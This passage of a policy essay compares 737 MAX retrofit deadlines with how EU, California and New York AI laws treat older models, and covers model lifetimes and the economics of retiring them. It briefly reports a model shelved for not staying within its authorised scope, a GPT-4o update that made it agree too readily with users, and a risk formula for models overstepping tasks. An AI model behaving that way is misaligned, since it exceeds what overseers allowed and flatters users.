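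Congress removed the obstacle in late December 2022. The amended law applies the alerting requirement only if the manufacturer applied for certification on or after December 27, 2020, so the MAX 7 and MAX 10 escaped it. In return, every MAX must eventually have two safety enhancements:

- a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system, which uses other flight data to provide an additional check on the two sensors
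- a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings

The law also accepts equivalents. CAPA's *FAA to review Boeing's proposed 737 MAX 10 enhanced flight crew alerting* describes a plan for Boeing to pay for the retrofits.

These enhancements give pilots less help than EICAS, but they address the false alarms that the crews had faced. With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but may be unable to identify which sensor is wrong, and an independent estimate helps it decide. In its 2014 cost argument, Boeing had compared full compliance, at more than $10 billion, only with keeping the old system. It left out an intermediate option, adding a way to silence the stick shaker, which might have cost far less.

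The exchange gave up a stricter standard for two new models but improved the whole MAX fleet, including hundreds of aircraft already in service that the original deadline would not have affected. Which approach protects more people depends partly on whether airlines would have bought a redesigned MAX 10 or ordered more MAX 8s and 9s.

### The MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the retrofit dates

The FAA approved the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing first had to update the flight-control software and the alerting system, and redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had earlier asked for permission to put the MAX 7 into service before fixing the anti-ice system. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) urged the FAA to refuse, and Boeing withdrew the request a few days later.

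The MAX 10 followed on October 20, after nearly 1,000 test flights. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law, though this refers to the law as Congress amended it. Customers have ordered 1,555 MAX 10s. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reports that the Canadian airline WestJet expects the first in early 2027, if Canadian regulators also approve the design.

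The MAX 10's approval triggers the new requirements for the rest of the fleet, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, notes. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), a notice from December 2025, explains that new aircraft have one year from that approval and aircraft in service have three. That gives these dates:

| Aircraft | When it must have both enhancements |
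|---|---|
| Any MAX that receives its first airworthiness certificate from October 20, 2027 | Before it receives the certificate |
| Any MAX already in service, or certificated before that date | By October 20, 2029 |
| NG and older 737s | Never, under this law |

Boeing can therefore keep delivering MAX 8s and 9s without the enhancements for another year, but owners will have to retrofit those planes within the two years after that. The FAA still has to certify the design changes for the other MAX models, and Boeing has to give airlines instructions in time to do the work. The agency plans to check that owners of US-registered aircraft meet the deadline.

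Because Congress tied the dates to the MAX 10, every delay in certifying that aircraft delayed the retrofits. If the FAA had approved the MAX 10 at the end of 2023, the whole fleet would have needed the enhancements by the end of 2026. The actual deadline is almost three years later, and nearly eleven years after the Lion Air crash. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, neither deadline would have taken effect. A fixed date would have avoided both problems, although it would have had to leave Boeing enough time to design and test the new equipment.

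## Which AI models the laws bind

Unlike the law on 737 MAX retrofits, the European Union's AI Act sets a fixed date by which older general-purpose AI models must comply. But it exempts many older AI products for as long as their makers don't change the design. California's and New York's laws have no cut-off date for existing models, but some of their duties apply only when a developer releases something new.

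The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a product built around one or more models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The company that puts a model or system on the market is its provider.

### The European dates

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Article 111 covers whatever was on the market before the relevant duties began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended that article, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current version, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, gives these dates:

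| What is on the market | Counts as old if it was there before | What the older ones must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
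| Either kind of high-risk system, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |

The Act's outright bans apply to old systems as well as new ones.

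Whether a general-purpose model counts as new depends on when its provider first made it available in the EU. A model that an American company released at home in 2024 but in the EU only in September 2025 is therefore new. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027, even if they modify the model in the meantime.

Even after August 2027, an older model may not have to meet every requirement in full. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't require a provider to retrain an old model to undo what it can no longer change. They also let the provider leave gaps in its account of the training data if the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as it discloses and justifies the gaps.

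### How the delay widened the exemption

The high-risk rules cover areas such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

It also moved the exemption's cut-off. The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The new wording refers to the date when the high-risk rules begin to apply, so the exemption also covers systems launched during the delay. For hiring systems, the rules and the cut-off both moved by 16 months. For regulated products, the rules moved by 12 months and the cut-off by 24.

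The exemption applies to a design and all its copies. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, which explain its purpose, one lawful sale before the cut-off exempts every later unit of the same "type and model". A company that sells its hiring program to one customer in November 2027 can keep selling it to others in 2035 if the design stays the same, much as a manufacturer can keep building an airliner under an old type certificate.

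Critics saw the problem before the amendment passed. In Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the Green member of the European Parliament Sergey Lagodinsky calls the provision "a loophole" and warns that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, since those have the most duties to avoid. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original act, says that a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely. (The article gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems, but in the official text that date applies only to the EU databases.)

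The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in appointing the authorities and testing bodies that companies would need. Without these, companies would have to guess how to comply and might have to redo the work. The Commission estimated that the whole package, which included the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

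Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk rules would have begun 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the present dates. Lawmakers instead fixed the start at those dates. This gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start, and with it an earlier cut-off.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but they don't explain why a system launched during the delay should be exempt afterwards. Lawmakers could have kept the old cut-off and given later systems until December 2027 to comply. They did something similar for general-purpose models, setting the cut-off and deadline two years apart. The Clean Air Act also has an early cut-off, which prevents a rush to build.

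The objection to an earlier cut-off is that companies would have had to retrofit finished products, at extra cost, to meet standards that did not exist when they designed them. But companies knew from 2024 what kinds of requirements were coming, so they had a weaker claim to have relied on the old rules than the owner of a 1965 boiler did.

The idea that companies will rush to market is still a prediction. A company that freezes its product to keep the exemption gives up improvements its customers may want, so the exemption is worth most to companies whose customers don't mind an old version.

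### Release duties and continuing duties in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It classifies a developer of such models as a "large frontier developer" if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

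A developer must publish a transparency report when it offers customers a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as a model's help with a biological weapon.

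Other duties cover all of a developer's frontier models, whatever their age:

- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- Every frontier developer must avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
- A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it each year.
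- A large developer must send the state a summary of risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

A frontier model released in 2025 needs no transparency report unless its developer substantially modifies it, but the rest of the law still applies to it. The developer's other duties continue even if it withdraws the model from customers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model.

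The compute threshold exempts many older models more completely than a cutoff date would. California took the figure of 10^26 from SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the figure as a rough proxy meant to capture the generation after GPT-4 and Claude 3. A law with a threshold set just above the existing models exempts them all without referring to their age, and it also exempts any later model that stays below the threshold.

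Further training can turn an older model into a frontier model. The count of training operations includes fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

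A future revision could take older models out of the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The definition of a frontier model is supposed to track "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the Legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations as newer models grew, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, although it would be as dangerous as before and might still have millions of users. A clause keeping already-covered models within the law would prevent this.

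### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared it with SB 53 as both stood in January 2026 and found the main provisions nearly identical. Both laws require a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and both require large developers to provide a framework and regular risk summaries that cover their other models.

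New York's law differs from California's in requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. They must renew the registration every two years. Because operating a model is enough, a company that only keeps serving an old model still has to register. California has no register and relies on officials to work out which developers its law covers. But New York's registration identifies the company, not the models it is running. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

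### When a changed model counts as new

Each of these laws needs a test for modifications. Developers can change an AI model every day and can make it more capable without changing its weights, a difficulty that mostly does not arise with coal plants and aircraft.

The European test for high-risk systems is whether their design has changed significantly. A recital to the original act equates such a change with a "substantial modification", a term the act defines. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

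That definition doesn't fit exempt systems well, because they never had an initial assessment under the act, so there is no list of planned changes to check a new change against. The part about purpose is easier to apply. A program that used to rank applicants and now rejects some without human review has probably changed its purpose. An accuracy fix is harder to classify. It affects how well the system would comply, and if that is enough to end the exemption, a company has a reason not to make the fix. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification.

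Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anything the original provider of a general-purpose model does to it after the main training run counts as work on the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, though this threshold is only indicative.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. A start-up that adds 1 × 10^25 stays below the limit of 2 × 10^25, a third of the original total, and does not become a provider. If it adds 3 × 10^25, it becomes a provider, though its documentation duties cover only the changes it made. If three companies in turn each add 20 percent of the original total, none of them reaches the limit, even though the final model has had 60 percent more training than the original.

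The guidelines also appear to favour established providers until the transition ends in August 2027. A company that released a model in 2024 could add 50 percent more training in 2026 and still have until that date to comply, because it would count as the same model. A start-up that downloaded the model's weights and did the same training would count as the provider of a new model and have to comply at once.

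A one-third rule can also miss changes that make a model more dangerous. Most of a model's compute goes into its first, general training. A small amount of later training, possibly using far less than 1 percent of the original compute, can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

California largely lets large developers decide when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, but their frameworks must explain how they decide. Kwon and Casper object that a company can treat each small change as immaterial. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may have quite different capabilities, even though no single change required disclosure.

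A large developer writes its own test, as if utilities could define routine maintenance for themselves under New Source Review. Still, the developer has to publish the test and follow it, so outsiders can criticise a lax one and officials can act if the company breaks it. Requiring developers to compare each version with the last one that had a published assessment, rather than with the version just before it, would deal with much of the problem.

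### New tools, longer thinking and internal use

A developer can give an old model a web browser, let it run programs or connect it to other models. It can also let the model work longer on each question, which usually improves the answers. None of this adds to the training compute that California counts, much as running a coal plant for longer hours does not by itself end the plant's exemption.

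Europe's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to covering such changes. According to Kwon and Casper, companies that sign it must update their safety reports on the most powerful models when capabilities change materially, for example through additional tools or more computation per answer. The provider still judges what is material, and it must reassess only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds.

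A developer's internal use of its own models is harder to see. Developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or start training runs. An old model that is fairly safe in a customer chat window can be riskier when used this way.

Under both state laws, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public report. The periodic summaries to the state are supposed to cover the risks of such a model. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" within the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

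In Europe, a company can put a system into service by starting to use it internally. The rules for models refer only to placing them on the market, but a recital treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into a system in service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in serious internal use. But the detailed safety reports under the code aren't due until the provider places the model on the market. Before then, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

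### One model family under each law

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it worldwide in June 2025. In February 2027 the developer releases a fine-tuned update. In April 2027 it gives the original weights a web browser and the ability to run code.

| Version | EU rules for general-purpose models | California | New York |
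|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2025 | Must comply by August 2027 | No release report; incident and framework duties since January 2026 | No release report; incident and framework duties from January 2027 |
| Fine-tuned update, February 2027 | The same model, so the same deadline | Report if the developer's own test counts it as substantially modified | The same as California |
| Same weights with new tools, April 2027 | The same model and deadline; a signatory of the code may later have to update its safety report | Probably no release report, because the model itself has not changed | Probably the same as California |

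The tools might increase the danger more than the update does, but they are less likely to require a new report. In California and New York, a developer could close this gap by counting new tools as a modification in its framework, which neither law prevents.

Suppose that another company builds a hiring product on the original model and first sells it in Europe in October 2027. The model's provider must already comply, but the hiring product is exempt from the high-risk rules. Replacing the original model with the fine-tuned version could end the exemption, depending on how much the product changes. If the provider later retires the original model, the hiring company will have to switch to another one and may lose the exemption. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't face that risk.

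### Established firms and newcomers

In the theory described earlier, established firms profit when the strictest standards apply to newcomers. The European exemption for high-risk systems could have that effect. Suppose complying costs €400,000 for a hiring program with 200 customers. A company that enters the market in 2028 has to recover €2,000 from each customer, while a rival that started in 2026 avoids that cost unless it redesigns its product. The act gives small and medium-sized firms some relief, including simpler documentation, but doesn't remove the difference.

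California's revenue threshold does the opposite, giving the smallest frontier developers the fewest duties. Companies whose models stay below 10^26 operations have none. The California Legislature said it wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies". A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 percent at a firm with $500 million in revenue, but 0.025 percent at a firm with $20 billion.

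A newcomer that grows quickly gets extra time, because the threshold is based on the previous year's revenue. If it earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in January 2028. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train a powerful model without ever reaching the threshold. A subsidiary of a large company can't use this gap, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

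The law is even less likely to cover small companies that modify other people's models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and adds a little training doesn't seem to meet that definition, even if it removes every safeguard. The original developer didn't make the modification, so perhaps no one has to report on the new version.

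In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become seriously dangerous and need further legislation. For now, the thresholds make entry easier but leave those models almost unregulated.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI laws to large developers, identified by a measure such as their total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasoned before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but its training compute would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold.

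Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that fail and are restarted. If a model keeps learning from its users, all of its daily operation might count as training. If a model designs a more efficient successor, the successor might be more powerful but fall below the threshold. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to structure their work to stay just under the threshold.

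A model's age would matter less if the law's trigger were based on the developer. Once a company met the spending test, the law could cover every model it runs, including old models, small models and those that customers never see. The company could not keep a model exempt by leaving it unmodified. Financial regulators similarly supervise a whole bank instead of approving each loan.

SB 53 already places its framework and incident duties on developers, but only on those that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. The duties also cover only models above that threshold. Dropping the compute test for large developers would extend the same duties to their older and smaller models.

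Spending is also an imperfect proxy. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, particularly as training methods improve or if it starts from open weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about five to ten American firms that spent hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier systems, and their approach suits that field better than one with many low-budget imitators. Without rules on affiliates and contractors, a company could avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several firms. The test could also cover a company that spends heavily on AI for harmless purposes.

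Regulating the whole company also wouldn't remove the need for a modification test, because the regulator would still have to decide which changes to an old model call for a fresh assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern particular models, and they don't propose company-level rules as the only form of AI regulation.

Laws that place duties on the developer are hardest to apply to open-weight models. If the company closes, or its spending falls below the threshold, the duties end but downloaded copies of the model remain in use. A regulator could pursue the people who run or modify those copies only under a rule that covers models or their uses.

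## How long AI models stay in use

An exemption for old models matters only while someone still runs them. Many coal boilers ran for more than 40 years under their exemptions, but the best-known commercial AI models have mostly lasted one to four years before their developers retired them for business reasons.

### Release and retirement dates

Developers offer models mainly through chat products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and through programming interfaces (APIs), which other companies' software uses to send requests. Those companies usually pay by the amount of text. The table gives API lifetimes for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini).

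| Model | Start of service | End of service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 1, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 |
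| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 |
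| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 (planned) | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, an independent tracker. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates but no release dates, so the Claude figures start from the date in each model's technical name, which can be a little earlier than the release. The Gemini dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations*, cloud documentation and release notes, and from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes those notes.

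The median life is 17 months, and lives seem to be getting shorter. The three models from 2023 lasted three years or more, while the six from 2025 lasted 12 to 17 months. The table leaves out models with no end date, which could bias this comparison because no model from 2025 has had time to last three years. But few models from 2025 lack an end date. Among the text models that OpenAI released through its API that year, only GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and two open-weight models have no announced end. Among Anthropic's models from that year, only Claude Haiku 4.5 has none.

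Europe's two-year grace period for general-purpose models from before August 2025 ends in August 2027. Every such model in the table should have left its developer's standard API by mid-January 2027. Unless a provider complies early, the grace period can therefore become a complete exemption for a short-lived model.

Models can also stay in use past the earliest shutdown date their developer announced. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would keep the first version of GPT-4 for at least another year. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut that version down on March 26, 2026, 21 months after the earliest date it had given. Google had planned to end Gemini 2.5 Pro as early as October 16, 2026. In September it said it would serve the model "until further notice", and in November it set a shutdown date of December 1.

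### Chat products change faster

OpenAI usually removes a model from ChatGPT well before it removes it from the API. This table combines the API dates with those in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Model | Months in ChatGPT | Months in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 32 |
| o3 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 17 |

ChatGPT users don't have to do anything when OpenAI withdraws a model. When it withdrew GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued on a newer model. But an API customer may have written software that relies on the old model's behavior, and has to test it again.

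GPT-4.5 was an exception. OpenAI ended API access in July 2025 but planned to keep the model in ChatGPT for paying users until late June 2026.

### Why developers retire models

A model's weights do not wear out as a boiler does, so a ten-year-old copy would answer questions exactly as it did when it was new. But as a model ages, its operator gives up more revenue by running it, because newer models can earn more from the same chips.

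A developer has to keep a model's weights loaded in chip memory to answer requests promptly. If a copy that can handle 1,000 requests a minute receives only 20, 98 percent of the capacity it takes up is unused and could serve a popular model instead. Anthropic says it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 for limiting its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them.

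Newer models can also be cheaper. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). In November 2026, Google launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 and $7.50. But new models don't always cost less than the ones they replace. In the forum thread *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a developer asked Google to keep its old Flash-Lite models until it had a replacement at a similar price. The developer's clients saw no reason to pay more for tasks that the old models already did well.

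Each extra version also needs testing and support, and makes it harder for customers to choose a model. OpenAI has cited reliability, simpler choices and declining use when announcing model retirements.

The developer can also replace a model everywhere at once, which no regulator or manufacturer could do with a country's boilers or airliners. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers moved to the new model even if they did nothing.

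### What keeps old models running

Many business customers stay with one version of a model, because even a better model can break software that depends on the old one's behaviour. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. Some OpenAI customers can arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its official shutdown, so the dates in the table don't always mark the end of use.

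Customers who have fine-tuned a model have more to lose, because OpenAI shuts down their versions along with the original. Limits on where data can be processed can also make it harder to switch to a newer model. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app said that its data had to stay in Canada, but that Google's newer models seemed to be available only through American, European or global processing.

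Other companies build models into their own products, and users of those products may not know which model they depend on. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its workflow software that any automated task using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anthropic retired both models on schedule.

Cloud companies that resell models may retire them earlier or later than the developer does. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models on its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. According to the aggregator page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft planned to drop GPT-4.1 from its cloud in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date.

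Ordinary users can also delay a retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Some subscribers liked GPT-4o's warm style, and some wanted more time to move their creative work to another model.

By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). The company withdrew the model again on February 13, after the protest had kept it in ChatGPT for about six months. Business customers could still use it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model themselves.

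Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. After retiring Claude Opus 3, it kept the model available to paying subscribers and to API customers who applied for access. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

Anthropic lists several downsides of retiring models, including the loss to researchers who want to compare models over time. It also interviews models before retiring them, in case their preferences matter morally. A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can bring it back into use, much as the Palisades nuclear plant could reopen under its old licence. A law that exempts old models should therefore specify whether the exemption still applies to a retired model that is brought back.

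### Open-weight models

Developers can't retire open-weight models, so these can stay in use for a very long time, as download counts suggest. In 2025, people and automated systems were still downloading Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, millions of times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But these are small models, and many of their users want a cheap component or a standard research example. Their popularity is weak evidence of how long people will run a large chat model from 2025, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

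Downloads are also a poor measure of use. One company might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a testing system might download the same files every night without serving any users. Private copies don't appear in the count.

Users of an open model still have an economic reason to switch, because a newer one may do more with the same chips. But each user decides separately, whereas a commercial developer can end all use of its model in a day. If 30 percent of an open model's users switched every year, 17 percent would still be using it after five years.

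### How compliance costs affect replacement

The delay formula from the replacement model can show how much a law would slow the retirement of a commercial AI model. Each year, a new model would earn more revenue than the old one and save on computing, and this combined advantage grows as the old model ages. The developer replaces the old model when the advantage covers the yearly cost of the new one, including its training cost spread over its life.

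Suppose a new model costs $150 million a year and its advantage over the old model grows by $100 million with each year the old model ages. The developer replaces the old model after 1.5 years, when the advantage equals the cost. If the law adds $10 million a year to the cost of only the new model, the developer waits until the advantage reaches $160 million, which takes 1.6 years. The delay is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

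All these figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the second one.

| Extra yearly cost of the new model | Yearly growth in its advantage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | 4 days |
| $10 million | $100 million | 5 weeks |
| $10 million | $20 million | 6 months |
| $100 million | $100 million | 1 year |

Good estimates of what the new laws cost a single frontier developer are hard to find. The European Commission's estimate of savings covers a whole package of changes, so it can't be used to work out one company's costs. As a rough guide, a developer that employed 30 people on compliance at $300,000 each would spend $9 million a year.

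Only costs that apply to new models but not old ones can delay replacement. In California, the release report could cause a delay, but the framework and incident duties could not, because they apply to old models too. If preparing the report cost $1 million, spread over a 17-month life, it would delay replacement by less than three days in the main example.

The delay could be much longer for a business whose products change more slowly. Suppose a company's hiring software is exempt from Europe's high-risk rules, and a redesign would end the exemption and add €400,000 a year in costs. If the advantage of redesigning grows by only €200,000 a year, the company waits an extra two years. New source bias is therefore more plausible for specialised AI products than for the general-purpose models they are built on.

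### When a rule delays the release

A law could also make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. The formula doesn't account for this delay, because a developer can't replace an old model with one it isn't allowed to release, however profitable the new one would be.

A developer replaces a model once it wants to switch and the new model is available. Suppose the developer wants to switch after 18 months and the new model is ready then. A one-year hold on the new model keeps the old one in service until month 30. If the new model is ready at month 12, the same hold ends at month 24, so the old model stays in service only 6 months longer. In the main example, a hold that delays replacement by a full year has the same effect as a compliance cost of $100 million a year.

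A delayed release also gives a developer less reason to retire the old model. If it retires models to free chips for new ones, it needs those chips less until the new model is released.

Several releases in 2026 came later than they might have. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17 (endoflife.date). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on September 30 (Business Today, October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*) and opened it to API customers generally on October 13.

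OpenAI's delay was voluntary, and so, apparently, was Google's. California's law doesn't make a developer wait for permission to release a model.

The OpenAI case also shows why a delayed release may not extend an old model's life. In June, before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI set December 11 as the end date for GPT-5 and o3. The date was unchanged in November, when OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, released in late September, as the replacement. A developer with several newer models can shelve one release and still retire its old models on time. A rule that held up all new releases for a year would leave fewer replacements for old models.

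### Updating an old model instead

Developers could also respond as aircraft manufacturers do, by updating an old design to avoid the rules for new ones. They do build on existing models. In June 2025, OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and referred readers to o3's safety report for full details because the underlying model was the same. OpenAI also changes models without renaming them. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o agree too readily with users, and in May 2026 it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant.

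Regulation probably doesn't explain the 2025 examples, because they came before the European duties for new models began that August. Further training usually costs much less than training a new model from scratch, so developers would often update old models whatever the rules were.

There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has updated an old model, rather than released a new one, to avoid rules that apply to new models. If many did, they might release fewer new models once the laws took effect. But OpenAI released GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2 between March and November 2026. This is weak evidence against avoidance, because developers rarely disclose whether a new version number means a new base model or more training of an old one. Evidence of a developer's motives may also be confined to internal records, since Boeing's reasons for its choices on the 737 MAX came to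 light largely through internal emails and minutes.

The incentive to keep older models in use is strongest in Europe, where a model keeps its grace period even after its provider updates it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been retiring their models from before August 2025, which suggests that they don't value the grace period much. But a retired model's weights may still be in use, since a developer can train them further and sell the result under a new name.

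## Whether older AI models are less safe

Keeping exempt coal boilers open made the air dirtier because they polluted more than newer ones. The same argument applies to AI only if an old model does more harm than its replacement would. No single measurement can establish that, because a newer model may refuse dangerous requests more often but also do more damage when it complies.

### Four parts of the risk

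A model's risk depends on what it can do, how it tends to behave when nobody is trying to misuse it, how well its safeguards resist people who are, and how widely people use it. These combine differently for the two main kinds of harm:

harm from misuse = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then succeeds × damage per success

harm from misbehaviour = tasks × chance that the model oversteps × damage when it does

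Greater capability makes an attack more likely to succeed and increases the damage it could do. Wider use increases the number of attempts and tasks. Because risk is the product of these factors, a model with poor safeguards can still be fairly harmless. GPT-2, a 2019 model that people still download, was never trained to refuse requests, but it is too weak to help much with an attack.

### What newer models can do

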